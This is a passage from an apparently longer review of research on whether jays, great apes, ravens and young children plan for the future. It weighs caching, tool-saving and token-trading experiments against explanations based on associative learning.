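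These results don't show that jays look ahead, because a bird could know how old each of its stores is without considering when it will next need one. Thom and Clayton tested whether jays take future timing into account by giving eight scrub jays mealworms to hide in three trays, which they returned to the birds after 1, 25 and 49 hours. The jays used all three trays about equally, even though mealworms spoil quickly and the earliest tray might seem the best place for them. In a second experiment, the jays hid an average of 5.2 worms when the tray would come back after 7 minutes and 5.0 when it would come back after 26 hours.

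Thom and Clayton are cautious about this result because the birds may never have learned which tray went with which delay. Still, it counts slightly against the view that jays imagine the particular occasion on which they will eat the food they are hiding. The breakfast experiments required the jays to know what was missing from a room in the mornings, which is general knowledge about a place, but not to work out how long they would have to wait.

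### Two explanations without foresight

One simple explanation of the caching results is that jays repeat what has worked. Suppose a jay finds peanuts in a tray when it badly wants them. It remembers hiding them there, and the reward makes it more likely to hide peanuts in that tray again. Amodio and colleagues call this the mnemonic association hypothesis. It's an unusual kind of associative learning, because memory has to link the reward to something the bird did hours or days before. Jays apparently do learn in something like this way. Clayton, Emery and Dickinson report in *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays* that jays cache less of a food that keeps turning up spoiled or stolen, even after delays too long for direct reward or punishment to work.

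This explains the satiety experiments well, since the jays changed their choices only after they had recovered some food. It also explains the behavior of the birds in de Kort's study, which learned which place was worth storing food in. But it cannot explain the breakfast experiments. Those jays hid food on a single evening and had never recovered any from the rooms, so they had no successful act to repeat.

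Shettleworth proposed the other lean explanation, the compensatory caching hypothesis. Jays may tend to hide each food where they have not usually found it, which would spread their supplies evenly. Even with no expectation about tomorrow, a jay following this rule would put nuts in the room without breakfast and kibble in the peanut room, as Raby's jays did. The rule could be useful in the wild, because a thief that found one store would not get all of one kind of food.

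Amodio and colleagues mention some support for it from wild American crows. Observers never saw the crows hide walnuts near the trees where they had collected them, and the crows sometimes carried the nuts up to two kilometres away. However, crows have other reasons to avoid hiding nuts under a walnut tree, such as the risk that other animals looking for walnuts will find them.

Compensatory caching does not explain the satiety results, because those depended on what the jays had eaten, not on which food a place usually lacked. The two lean explanations together can cover all the published results, but neither can alone. A jay could easily have both tendencies, but each needs its own evidence, because otherwise it would be too easy to dismiss foresight by inventing a new tendency for every experiment.

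### Three rooms and two timetables

In Raby's experiments, the room that had usually lacked a food was also the room where the jays could expect to lack it next. Planning and compensatory caching therefore predicted the same behaviour. Amodio and colleagues tested Eurasian jays in an experiment designed so that the two explanations predicted different behaviour.

For nine days, each jay visited one of three rooms every morning. The rooms rotated on a three-day cycle while the food alternated between powdered peanuts and powdered macadamia nuts. A bird that began with peanuts in room A would have had these experiences:

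| Room | Food on its three visits | Food expected next | A planning jay should hide | A compensating jay should hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | peanuts, macadamias, peanuts | macadamias | peanuts | macadamias |
| B | macadamias, peanuts, macadamias | peanuts | macadamias | peanuts |
| C | peanuts, macadamias, peanuts | macadamias | peanuts | macadamias |

In room A, for instance, peanuts had been more common, so a jay trying to even out the supply should hide macadamias there. But the timetable called for macadamias on the next visit, so a jay preparing for that visit should hide peanuts. A jay that planned only for the next day would put peanuts in room A and ignore the other two rooms. On the ninth day, about three hours after the last visit, the experimenters gave each bird 25 peanuts, 25 macadamia halves and 15 minutes to hide them in any of the rooms.

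Nine jays entered the study, and six reached the test. Amodio and colleagues then used Bayesian model comparison to assess 13 statistical models of where the jays might cache the nuts. For each model, they calculated how probable the actual counts would be if it were true, averaging over the caching rates it allowed. The resulting model probabilities add up to 1 across the 13 models, so they rank those models against one another but can't rule out an explanation that wasn't included.

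A model in which each bird had its own favourite food, regardless of the room, received a probability of 0.997. The best version of the planning hypothesis received 0.0014 and compensatory caching 0.00001. The raw counts show why. A jay named Caracas hid 28 peanuts, fairly evenly across the rooms, and no macadamias. Quito hid nothing and Wellington hid one nut. Only Lisbon cached as a planner should have, and it hid just seven nuts. Without Lisbon, compensatory caching would have scored slightly better than planning, though both would still have done very badly.

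The researchers suspected that the task was too complicated, so the following year they ran a simpler, preregistered version. Each room now either had food or didn't, still on the alternating timetable. Six birds completed the test. A model in which the birds treated all the rooms alike again performed best, at 0.72, with compensatory caching at 0.16 and planning at 0.002. Caracas hid 7, 8 and 7 nuts in the three rooms, and Quito hid 9, 8 and 8.

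These experiments give no evidence that Eurasian jays plan, but they don't refute the 2007 finding, because they used a different species and a much more demanding schedule. Raby's jays only had to learn which room had breakfast, whereas these jays would have had to combine two overlapping cycles. Amodio and colleagues also note that the birds lived in a group and could see others using the rooms, and that one test per bird might miss a moderate effect.

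The experiments also differed in how long the birds went without food, which seems at least as important. Raby's jays faced two hours without breakfast after a night without food. In the simpler experiment, the Eurasian jays had gone about an hour and a half without their usual food, spent 15 minutes in a room, and then returned to an aviary where they could eat. Even a jay that understood this schedule perfectly would have had little reason to prepare for it.

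The study counts at least as strongly against compensatory caching. This hypothesis had seemed a simple explanation for the breakfast results, but the first experiment designed to distinguish it from planning found no evidence for it. A sceptic who uses it to explain the behaviour of Raby's jays still needs to show that jays cache this way when planning would lead them to cache differently.

### Simulated jays

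Brea, Clayton and Gerstner built simulated birds that could not imagine the future and put them through 28 published caching experiments to see whether they would reproduce the published results. Two of the three researchers also worked on the three-room study.

Each simulated bird had a level of hunger for every food, a memory of what it had hidden and how long ago, and a set of numbers for how inclined it was to hide each food in each place. Its inclination to hide a food in a place grew if it went back and found the food fresh, and shrank if the food was spoiled or missing. This is the repeated-action explanation in mathematical form and an example of model-free learning, because the bird never works out what an action will lead to.

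The breakfast experiments, where the jays had recovered nothing, required another rule. Whenever a bird was very hungry for a certain food and could see a possible hiding place, its inclination to hide that food there slowly increased. This inclination, *w*, is measured on a scale from 0 to 1 and rises at a rate of (1 − *w*)/*τ*, where *τ* is a time constant between 100 and 500 minutes. If *w* starts at 0.2 and *τ* is 300 minutes, three hungry mornings of two hours each would raise *w* to about 0.76 in the empty room. In the breakfast room, where the bird soon eats its fill, *w* would hardly change. When the nuts arrive on the sixth evening, the simulated bird hides more of them in the empty room. It is responding only to where it has been hungry, although it looks as if it is preparing for the next day.

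This rule might also explain why the Eurasian jays showed no preference. It applies only when hunger is above 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the settings that Brea and colleagues allow, a well-fed bird that then went without food for an hour and three quarters would reach about 0.88 at most. The rule would therefore never apply, and the bird would treat the three rooms alike, as most of the real jays did. Brea and colleagues chose these settings by hand, so the exact figure is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that the three-room study is stronger evidence against a general tendency to spread food evenly than against a tendency to hide food where the bird has been very hungry.

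About half of the simulated runs matched the original pattern of significant and non-significant results when they used as many birds as the original experiments. With ten times as many birds, 85 to 90 percent did. Brea and colleagues also simulated a bird that planned by searching its memory for similar situations and replaying what had happened next, but it did no better overall. They conclude that mental time travel is not necessary to explain the 28 experiments.

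That conclusion is fair, but the model shows only that an animal without foresight could have produced these results, and the planning version did about as well. Brea and colleagues also had to adjust the settings separately for each experiment, because no single set could capture how much the results varied. They already knew about the breakfast results when they gave the model the hunger rule that accounts for them. A better test would be whether the rule can predict behavior that nobody has yet seen in jays.

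The one direct attempt to repeat the breakfast experiments in another species, the Canada jay, failed. Brea and colleagues suggest that six birds may have been too few, since even their simulated jays often gave no statistically significant result in groups of that size. The finding in scrub jays still rests largely on the original experiments, and Amodio and colleagues rightly call for someone to repeat them.

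Repeating the experiment with one change could also separate the hunger rule from planning. After the jays had learned which room lacked breakfast, the experimenters could teach them, in a different place, a signal that meant the two rooms were about to swap roles. If the signal came just before the evening when the jays were given whole nuts, jays following the hunger rule would still store more nuts in the room where they had gone hungry, while jays planning for breakfast would store more in the other room.

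## Saving tools and setting out early: great apes

Jays inherit the habit of hiding food, so a critic can usually suggest an inherited rule for what they hide and where. That is harder with an ape that saves a plastic pipe, because apes did not evolve with plastic pipes. But an ape has to learn what a pipe is for before anyone can test it, and it gets food each time it uses one during training, so it may save the pipe simply because it has come to like pipes.

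### Pipes, hooks and grapes

In Mulcahy and Call's 2006 study, bonobos and orangutans first learned to get grapes out of an apparatus by pushing a plastic pipe into it. The experimenters then blocked the apparatus with a transparent panel and gave an ape five minutes in the room with an assortment of objects, most of them useless for the task, such as a bowl and a dish. Next, they moved the ape to a waiting room and removed any objects it had left behind. An hour later the ape could return, and the panel was gone. To get the grapes, the ape had to take a pipe with it, keep it for an hour and bring it back.

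Accounts differ on whether the set of tools included one that worked or two, but Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, puts the chance of picking a working tool at random at 25 percent. An ape that chose at random would have got the grapes less often than that, because it also had to bring the tool back.

Three bonobos and three orangutans had 16 trials each. They succeeded 7 times on average, but Science News' *Mental Leap* reports a range from 2 to 15. Dokana, a female orangutan, was the most successful. She and a bonobo named Kuno also did the 14-hour overnight version. Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead* reports that Kuno succeeded in 8 of 12 attempts, a better rate than with the one-hour wait, and Dokana in more than half of hers.

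An ape could choose the right tool for the right reason and then forget to bring it back, so an average of 7 out of 16 doesn't necessarily mean that apes plan poorly. Young children forget in this way too. *It is about time* (Martin-Ordas, 2020) describes unpublished results from children aged three to five, who put a tool they would need later into a bag. Fifteen minutes later, when it was time to use the tool, only 14 percent remembered the bag without a prompt.

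Once, an orangutan came back with the wrong tool and reshaped it into one that worked. Mulcahy found this the most impressive event of the study. The repair is good evidence that the orangutan knew what the apparatus required. But the apparatus was in front of it by then, so we can infer little about what it was thinking an hour earlier.

The third experiment used a different tool, a hook for reaching a bottle of juice. This time the apparatus was out of sight while the apes chose, in case seeing the food had made them hungry and drawn them to the tool. The apes took the hook more often than chance would predict. They also brought back more hooks than useless objects, but Osvath notes that this difference was not statistically significant. *Apes save tools for future use* claims that apes did not need to see the apparatus, but the evidence for this is stronger for choosing the tool than for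 bringing it back.

In the last experiment, Mulcahy and Call tested whether apes bring a tool back merely because they get food when they do. New apes chose among the same objects as before, but when they returned an hour later, there was no apparatus, and any ape that had brought the hook got the reward without using it. If a simple link between hook and food were enough, these apes should have brought the hook as often as the earlier apes did, but they brought it significantly less often. According to Science News, two of the four never brought it and the other two seldom did.

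This control is useful but not decisive. Osvath describes the new apes as naive about what the hook was for, whereas those in the third experiment had earned juice with it. If he is right, the new apes had had little chance to become attracted to the hook, so learning from reward could also explain why they took it less often. In addition, an ape that never brought the hook back never found out that doing so earned a reward. A better control would have given all the apes the same number of rewards for using the hook, then let some of them discover that the apparatus was permanently gone.

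The psychologist Daniel Povinelli thought learning could explain all of the study's results. The apes had been trained only with the pipe, so the other objects "might as well be books of Shakespeare", he told Science News. He also pointed out that most of the apes did not bring the pipe consistently until about halfway through their trials, as one would expect if they were gradually learning that it led to grapes. Suddendorf called the study the most extensive demonstration of foresight yet in nonhuman primates, but he too thought the apes could have learned the link over repeated trials. He also objected that they may have wanted the grapes all along.

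Povinelli's point about gradual improvement applies to most of the apes but not to Dokana. She failed only once in 16 trials, so she can't have learned much from her failures during the test. She could still have come to like the pipe during training, when it always led to grapes, and this might explain why she picked it up and perhaps why she held on to it for an hour. Call himself said in Science Update's *Ape Planning* (2006) that the result did not show "the same depth and the same sophistication" as human thinking about the future.

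### A straw for fruit soup

Mathias Osvath and Helena Osvath designed their 2008 study to address the possibility that apes merely like the tool. According to Live Science's *Like Humans, Other Apes Plan Ahead*, they showed two female chimpanzees and one male orangutan at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden how to suck fruit soup out of an apparatus through a hose. Each ape had only one training trial, so the hose had little time to become attractive through reward before the tests began.

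In the first experiment, the experimenters offered each ape four familiar objects, including the hose, and let it take one. While choosing, the ape could not see the place where it had found the soup. It then spent 70 minutes in the compound with its group before it could visit the apparatus. The apes chose the hose almost every time, and they usually kept it and got the soup.

In the second experiment, the tray also held a grape, which the apes were very fond of and could eat immediately. They still chose the hose significantly more often than expected by chance.

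The Osvaths thought this was a better test of imagining the future than letting an animal drink its fill and seeing whether it provides for later thirst. It is hard to imagine being thirsty just after a long drink, and a person who fills a bottle then is probably relying on the knowledge that thirst comes back. The Osvaths argued that if the prospect of soup can outweigh a grape available immediately, that prospect must be arousing some desire now, and imagining the soup could do that.

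Planning could explain why the apes chose the hose over a grape, but so could a learned liking for the hose. If the hose had led to a large helping of soup before, it may have become more attractive than one grape, and an ape could choose it without thinking about the future. Lind points out that self-control can come from associative learning, as when young predators learn to stalk and wait because waiting leads to food. The result also doesn't contradict the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, since the apes presumably wanted soup when they chose the hose.

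The third experiment directly tested whether the apes had simply learned to like hoses. After an ape had taken the hose from one tray, the experimenters immediately offered it a second tray with another hose and a grape. The Osvaths reasoned that if the apes valued hoses for their own sake, they should take the second hose too. The apes took the grape every time, which makes sense if they wanted the hose to get soup, since a second hose would have been useless.

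However, an animal may like something without wanting a second one. A child may prefer a toy car to a sweet but, once they have the car, prefer the sweet to another identical car. The experiment therefore rules out only the version of learned liking in which the attraction stays the same whatever the animal already has.

In the last experiment, each tray held one familiar object and three that the apes had never seen, one of which would work as a straw. The new tools looked very different from the original hose, at least to human eyes. The apes picked the working ones significantly more often than chance and used most of them to get soup. They had never been rewarded for using these objects, so they must have been responding to something the new tools had in common with the hose. That could have been a superficial resemblance, but more likely they could see what would work as a straw.

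Suddendorf, Corballis and Collier-Baker criticised all four experiments in 2009 and maintained that only humans have episodic foresight. Osvath replied that they had missed how each experiment served as a control for the others. His reply works well against the explanation that the apes simply liked the hose, which can account for the first two experiments but not the last. It works less well against an explanation that William Roberts and Miranda Feeney proposed for the tool studies in general. They suggested that an ape may understand what a tool does, and value it for that, without anticipating that it will use it an hour later, much as a person might buy a good corkscrew with no particular bottle in mind. All four of the Osvaths' experiments are compatible with this explanation.

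### Making tools in advance

An ape that values tools only for what they can do should have no reason to prefer raw material that can't yet do anything. In *Apes Produce Tools for Future Use*, Bräuer and Call (2015) therefore gave apes two boards of soft wood that the apes had to split into sticks before using. The apparatus had eight transparent tubes, and an ape could push a grape out of a tube by inserting a stick. Each stick worked only once because the ape could not pull it out again.

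The apes had eight minutes alone with the boards while a barrier blocked the tubes. They then had either 120 or 50 seconds to use the sticks they had made. In some trials all eight tubes held a grape, so an ape needed eight sticks. In others only one tube held a grape. In the rest, the grapes lay on a table, and the apes could take them by hand once the experimenter removed a panel.

Twenty-five chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans took part, including Dokana and Kuno. They prepared sticks mainly when they would need them. A general liking for sticks or for splitting wood does not easily explain this. But when they needed eight sticks, they prepared fewer than two on average, and they did not prepare more when given less time at the tubes.

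This may be a less serious limit on their foresight than it seems. The apes acted as if they knew they would need a stick but not how many, but preparing too few often did them little harm. Some skilled apes could make a new stick in five or ten seconds, and many got most of the grapes by making more once the barrier was gone. The apparatus also stayed in view during the eight minutes of preparation, so the apes didn't have to keep an absent problem in mind, as they did in the overnight trials. The experiment is still good evidence that apes can match their preparations to a problem they can see.

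### Tokens to trade

In a study published in 2008, Valérie Dufour and Elisabeth Sterck tested whether chimpanzees would save an object to trade later, rather than a tool to use. They first trained the chimpanzees to give a human a certain object in exchange for food. They then let each chimpanzee into a room that contained this object among others, and an hour later gave it the chance to trade. The chimpanzees brought the right object no more often than expected by chance.

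The chimpanzees did no better when the token was the only kind of object in the room. Yet the same chimpanzees saved a tool for later when Dufour and Sterck repeated part of Mulcahy and Call's study. Suddendorf and Corballis took the failure with tokens as a sign that great apes' foresight is surprisingly poor.

Osvath and Persson (2013), in *Great apes can defer exchange*, repeated the main experiment at Furuvik with two chimpanzees and two orangutans. The apes had to trade a strip of bent metal, for which none of them had shown a preference beforehand. After 5 to 14 training trials, all four could reliably fetch the strip and exchange it for a piece of banana.

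Osvath and Persson suspected that Dufour and Sterck's way of offering the objects had caused the failure, so they tested two ways of offering them. In one, an experimenter held out a tray of four objects and the ape took one. In the other, as in the original study, the objects lay on the floor of a room with no human present, and the ape could take as many as it liked. In both cases, a different person asked for the strip 15 minutes later in another place.

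| Ape | Took the strip from the tray | Then traded it | Took the strip from the room | Then traded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manda (chimpanzee) | 9 of 13 trials | 9 times | 12 of 12 trials | 6 times |
| Maria-Magdalena (chimpanzee) | refused to take part | | 7 of 12 trials | 7 times |
| Naong (orangutan) | 12 of 13 trials | 11 times | 7 of the 8 trials in which he entered | 7 times |
| Dunja (orangutan) | 11 of 14 trials | never | refused to enter | never |

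Dunja's record with the tray is less bad than it looks, because each time she chose the strip, she went to join Naong and he took it from her.

Three of the four apes could therefore save an object to trade, and two of them did so with both ways of choosing, so the way of choosing probably doesn't explain the earlier failure. The other objects may have mattered more. In Dufour and Sterck's study, they were associated with foods of their own, and three of the six chimpanzees may have taken the objects they liked best. At Furuvik, the other objects had never led to food. But the other objects can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier chimpanzees also failed when there were none.

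Bräuer and Call also mention the possibility that the chimpanzees had grown used to having tokens available during their many training sessions and did not expect to be without one.

The most plausible explanation is everyday experience of trading. Keepers at Furuvik routinely swap food for objects they want removed from the enclosure, so the apes there have learned, over years and in many situations, that they can exchange objects for food. Dunja, who did worst, had arrived only a year before the study, though her former keepers reported that she had often traded before she moved. The shorter delay at Furuvik may also have helped. With four apes and several differences between the studies, nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

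Osvath and Persson acknowledge that their apes may not have planned at all. An ape might take the metal strip because training has made it attractive, and later hand it over because someone asks for it and the ape remembers having it. They add that this explanation can't be sufficient, because Dufour and Sterck's chimpanzees had been trained at least as heavily and still failed. That is a fair reason to think that something besides the object's value matters, but that something could be another kind of learning, such as learning that people can be relied on to trade, rather than foresight.

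Monkeys have done worse. Bourjade and colleagues found in 2012 that brown capuchins and Tonkean macaques failed a similar trading task. Dekleva and colleagues reported the same year that long-tailed macaques would not select and carry a tool for later use without extensive training. They failed even when given immediate reminders of the reward, so their difficulty may have had little to do with the future. Osvath mentions an unpublished pilot with one squirrel monkey, which seemed to anticipate a reward an hour away but couldn't resist food in front of it.

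Perhaps monkeys have trouble connecting a choice with something that happens much later. In Paxton and Hampton's experiments on thirst, rhesus macaques that had kept taking the larger, thirst-inducing helping switched to the smaller one when choosing it brought water back in less than a minute. If longer delays prevent monkeys from learning what their choices lead to, their failures show a limit on learning, and they may still be able to plan with what they know. The contrast with apes is still suggestive, because apes often succeeded after very little training.

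The positive results come from only a few animals. The Osvaths tested three apes, two of which, Maria-Magdalena and Naong, also took part in the trading study. The results show that some apes can do these things, but not how common the ability is or what kind of upbringing it requires.

### Tools carried through the forest

Wild chimpanzees also bring tools to places where they will need them, and no experimenter has trained them to do it. Musgrave, Koni and colleagues (2023), in *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts*, studied chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle, a forest in the Republic of Congo. These chimpanzees use several tools to eat termites. At an underground nest, a chimpanzee pushes a stout stick into the earth to make a tunnel, then inserts a thin, flexible stem with a frayed tip and pulls it out with termites clinging to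 it.

Cameras at the nests recorded about 25 hours of termite gathering over a year. Adult chimpanzees arrived carrying 120 of the 143 fishing stems they used, or 84 percent, but only 4 of the 21 puncturing sticks. They picked up another 13 of the sticks at the nests on arrival. The difference makes sense because the stems are fragile and seldom outlast a visit, whereas the sticks last for weeks or months and chimpanzees leave them at the nests. They never brought a third tool, a twig for clearing holes in nests above ground, which they don't strictly need and can make from almost any plant.

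The chimpanzees brought the tool that they would need and might not find at the termite nest. They would not show this pattern if they merely liked to carry plants there. An individual could still have learned separately, over years of good and bad visits, that stems were worth bringing but twigs were not. Juveniles, which had less time to learn, arrived with 61 percent of their fishing stems. Musgrave and colleagues expected the chimpanzees to prepare for later steps of a task as well as the first, but to do so for a need they already felt, such as hunger or a desire for termites.

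Musgrave and colleagues also describe a more telling observation from the Taï forest, where chimpanzees crack nuts with hammers on fixed anvils. The chimpanzees choose heavier hammers when the anvil is near and lighter ones when they have farther to carry them, even if the anvil is out of sight. The distance to a place they can't see seems to affect which hammer they pick up, which is close to what planning requires. Alternatively, they may have learned which hammer suits each familiar spot. Researchers could test this by watching which hammers chimpanzees choose when they find some in a place where there have never been any before.

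### Getting up early for figs

Karline Janmaat and her colleagues looked for planning in how chimpanzees travel. They followed five wild females for a total of 275 days, recording where each one slept, when she left her nest and where she ate breakfast. The results, published in 2014, showed that the females set out earlier when heading for fruit that other species were also likely to want. They were also more likely to have nested on the way to breakfast when they were going to eat figs, which are available for a shorter time than other fruits.

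Both findings held after the researchers accounted for other influences, such as temperature. The researchers also excluded all visits to a breakfast tree after the first, in case the chimpanzees were repeating what they had done the day before. But Thom and Clayton point out that the females were adults who had been finding breakfast for years before the study began. They could already have learned that late arrivals find few figs left, and excluding repeat visits does not rule that out.

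This objection is correct, and it would defeat the claim that a chimpanzee imagines the coming morning. But if she knows from experience that figs go quickly, remembers where the fig tree is and leaves early for that reason, she is still planning, using general knowledge. A sceptic who denies that she plans at all would have to suppose that she has learned a habit of leaving early when figs are in season, without any thought of where she is going. That is possible, but it fits less easily with her choice of a nest site on the way to a particular tree.

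Thom and Clayton also doubt that the study tests the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, since a chimpanzee is probably already hungry when it sets off for breakfast. Nest building the evening before is a better test of it, though nobody measured how hungry the females were when they built their nests.

The great advantage of such field studies is that the animals solve problems that matter to them in their own way. Nobody has taught them that a certain object leads to food, and no experimenter is offering it. If apes plan at all, planning is likely to be useful in these situations. But field researchers usually don't know what an animal learned before they arrived, and they can't change one circumstance while keeping the rest the same. Adjusting statistically for temperature is a poor substitute for controlling which trees have fruit. Thom and Clayton suggest that it would help to detain a chimpanzee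 briefly in the morning and see whether she changes course for a tree that is less likely to be bare by the time she gets there.

The primatologist Carel van Schaik told Science News that male orangutans in the wild often give "long calls" that let others know which way they will travel a couple of hours later. If the direction of the call predicts the later journey, the orangutan may have chosen its route in advance. But it might also call in the direction it is already moving and then keep going that way. Calls that predicted a change of direction would be much better evidence of planning.

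### The chimpanzee who stored stones

Furuvik also housed Santino, a male chimpanzee who threw stones at visitors. He gathered the stones calmly, often hours before the agitated displays in which he threw them. Osvath published the case in 2009, drawing on about ten years of observations by zoo staff.

Santino's behavior bears more directly on the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis than any other evidence from apes. The apes that saved tools probably wanted the food while they were choosing, but Santino seemed to be preparing for a state of excitement that he wasn't in at the time. He also had no trainer, and the zoo certainly didn't reward him for it.

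Visitors may have rewarded him without meaning to. If they shrieked and ran, and he enjoyed that, he could have come to like having stones at hand because it had led to satisfying displays. The hours between gathering and throwing make such learning harder, but jays apparently change what they store in response to outcomes that are delayed at least as long. Observers also can't be sure that he felt as calm as he looked.

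Later, Osvath and Elin Karvonen reported that Santino had begun to make some of his missiles by breaking pieces of cement off his enclosure, and that he hid them under hay before visitors came. Bräuer and Call describe this as an attempt to keep the missiles from the caretakers, who had been removing them. *A New Frontier in Animal Intelligence*, in Scientific American, says he hid them to put visitors off their guard so that he could ambush them at close range. Either plan would be impressive, but the same behaviour fits both explanations, which shows how much observers have to infer about his purpose.

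Nobody could test Santino's behaviour under controlled conditions. Bräuer and Call ran their wooden-board experiment partly to see whether other apes would also make things before they needed them. The apes did, but only for a task already in front of them.

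## Choosing tools and tokens for later: ravens and New Caledonian crows

An ape that saves a plastic pipe can't be following an inherited rule about pipes. Until 2017 nobody could make the same argument about a bird, because the experiments on planning in corvids had all relied on food caching. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, gave ravens two tasks that didn't involve storing food. In one, the ravens had to save a tool, and in the other, a token to trade with a human for food.

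Ravens don't habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild, so an inherited caching habit can't explain how a raven knows which of four objects opens a box. Researchers had already given apes similar tasks, so Kabadayi and Osvath could also compare ravens with apes.

Caching may still have helped the ravens in another way, because they saved the objects by hiding them. Valérie Dufour, who had tested chimpanzees with tokens, points out in Milius's *Ravens pass tests of planning ahead in unnatural tasks* that food-caching birds naturally keep track of what they have hidden and where. Apes in these tests often left the tool behind. A raven might do better than an ape simply because it is good at keeping things, so its choice of object is better evidence of planning than whether it still has the object later.

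### A stone and a bottle cap

Kabadayi and Osvath tested five hand-raised adult ravens, four in each task. One male was too afraid of the tool apparatus to take part, and one female had not been trained to barter.

In the tool task, each raven first learned to get food out of a box with a stone of the right size. After doing this five times, it could try several other objects, none of which worked. The next day it saw the box with food inside but had no stone, and it watched the experimenters take the box away. An hour later, in a different place, they let it take one object from a tray holding the stone and three of the objects that didn't work. They brought the box back 15 minutes later.

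Over 14 trials each, the ravens chose the stone and then used it about 11 times on average. Kabadayi and Osvath report this as 78.6 percent, but the counts for the individual birds come to 43 out of 56, or 76.8 percent. One female lowered the average because she invented a way to open the box without the stone on her ninth trial, and the experimenters had to leave her out of the later tool tests.

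The ravens practised exchanging a token, a bottle cap, for food 35 times. Then an experimenter asked them for a cap when they didn't have one. An hour later, someone who had never traded with them offered three trays, one after another, each with a bottle cap and three distractors. The ravens took the cap 143 times out of 144. When the trader appeared 15 minutes later, they handed over 77.6 percent of the caps they had taken.

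The next experiment lengthened the wait to 17 hours, so the ravens had to keep the object overnight. Each raven had six trials. The three in the tool task succeeded 88.8 percent of the time, and the four in the token task succeeded 95.8 percent of the time. They did at least as well as with a 15-minute wait, although they had more practice by then.

Kabadayi and Osvath then added a piece of food to the tray that the ravens could eat at once, but that was less attractive than the food they could get by waiting 15 minutes. The ravens chose the stone in 73.8 percent of trials and the bottle cap in 73.2 percent, and took the food in the rest. When the tray held no stone or cap, they took the food every time, so they did want it.

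In the last experiment, the ravens could get the reward much sooner. A raven walked past the box, or past the person it could trade with, on its way to the tray. It could see neither while it chose, but it could use the object soon afterwards. The ravens now passed up the food in every trial.

### What a first trial can rule out

Kabadayi and Osvath emphasize what each raven did on its first trial. An animal that succeeds only after several attempts may have learned during the test that a certain object brings a reward, as Povinelli suspected of the apes with their pipes. On its first trial, a raven has never experienced the delay or the result of taking the wrong object.

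All five ravens chose the right object the first time they faced either task. Only one of the four objects was useful, so the probability of all five choosing correctly by chance was (1/4)⁵, or about 0.001. Four of the five also kept the object and used it. Across both tasks, the ravens chose correctly in all eight first trials and earned a reward in six.

These results rule out random choice and a habit formed during the test. But before the test began, the ravens had earned food with the stone five times or with the bottle cap 35 times. If that was enough to make the object attractive, they would choose it on the first trial without any thought of the box or the trader coming back.

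The same difference in training weakens one of the paper's more striking claims, that the ravens did better on their first trials than four-year-old children did in a comparable test. The children were tested in Redshaw and Suddendorf's 2013 study, *Foresight beyond the very next event*. In one task, an experimenter told a child that an elephant puppet liked bananas but that there were none to give it. The child later had to pick a plastic banana out of six plastic foods. Across the study's tasks, children picked the right item 91.7 percent of the time when they could choose straight away, but did significantly worse after a delay. The ravens had already solved their problem many times, while the children had never fed the elephant a banana and had to remember a problem they had not yet solved.

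### The quarrel over the ravens

Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf published a critique within months. The main objection, which Redshaw and Taylor had already explained in Scientific American's *Nevermore, or Tomorrow?*, was that the ravens could simply have learned to associate the tool with excellent food. Unlike the distractors, the stone and the bottle cap had previously brought rewards. Since the same object was right on every trial of a task, a raven never had to consider which problem was coming next.

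Research on parrots makes the objection more plausible. In *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, Rössler and Auersperg (2022) describe an experiment in which parrots chose between a piece of food and a token they could exchange for food. Most chose the better option when one was worth more. But when the two were worth the same, about half of the African grey parrots and some of the blue-headed macaws took the token, even though they then had to exchange it. They may have come to like the tokens or enjoy the exchange. Some evidence also suggests that parrots sometimes prefer to work for food they could have without working. If any of these explanations is right, an animal can choose a token for reasons other than the extra food it will bring.

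Osvath and Kabadayi (2018), in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*, stood by their conclusion. The original study's best evidence against the critics comes from the two experiments with food on the tray. Kabadayi (2017), in his thesis *Planning and inhibition in corvids*, reasoned that if the ravens had found the stone more rewarding in itself than the food, they should always have taken the stone. They took it every time when the reward was near, but only about three times in four when they had to wait 15 minutes. They seemed to value the stone for the reward it would bring, and to take into account how soon they would get it.

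This is a sound argument against the idea that the stone had one fixed value, well above that of the food. It is weaker if the two values were close, because an animal that likes two things about equally will sometimes choose each. That doesn't explain the rise to 100 percent, but learned attraction can if it weakens when the reward is delayed. In the last experiment, the ravens also walked past the box or the trader just before choosing, and seeing either one could have briefly made the stone or the cap more attractive. Kabadayi and Osvath could have separated these explanations by letting the ravens pass the box in every trial and changing only the wait.

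Redshaw proposed a simpler check, destroying the box in front of the raven. A raven that wants the stone for opening the box should then lose interest in the stone and take something else. Taylor and Redshaw also wanted the ravens to be offered a second tool, as the Osvaths' apes were offered a second hose. The ravens' token task came close to this test, since each raven was shown three trays in a row, and they kept taking caps. That doesn't count against them, because they could trade every cap they kept, whereas a second hose was useless to an ape.

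Kabadayi is more cautious in his thesis than the title of the published paper might suggest. He writes that the study found that ravens and apes behaved similarly, but that researchers can't yet assume they use the same kind of memory. He also suggests that seeing the objects on the tray may have reminded the ravens of the task, and perhaps of the wait that came with it.

A reminder of this kind could lead to planning or to something simpler. If the stone reminds a raven of the box, and the raven takes the stone because it expects to meet the box again, it is planning. But if the memory of the box only makes the stone more appealing, as the smell of a bakery might make someone want bread, the raven needn't expect anything. The raven would pick up the stone in either case, so researchers can't distinguish the two explanations with a test in which the stone is always the right answer.

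These ravens may not have been typical. Markus Boeckle, a psychologist who welcomed the study as the first clear evidence of its kind, told Scientific American that the five hand-raised birds might be exceptionally intelligent for ravens.

### Children with two good tokens

Critics had raised the same objection to spoon tests with animals for years, but children take spoon tests too. *A novel test of flexible planning in relation to executive function* (Miller and colleagues, 2020) discusses earlier studies which found that four- and five-year-olds can choose the right tool for a problem they saw 15 minutes before. Three-year-olds could choose correctly only when they needed the tool immediately. Many psychologists concluded that foresight develops at around four.

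*Are four-year-olds able to plan for the future?* (University of St Andrews, 2018) describes how Katherine Dickerson, James Ainge and Amanda Seed tested whether children could pass planning tasks by association. They taught children to use two vending machines, one that took a triangular token and one that took a square token, and then removed the triangle machine. Later, each child could choose a triangle, a square or some other shape.

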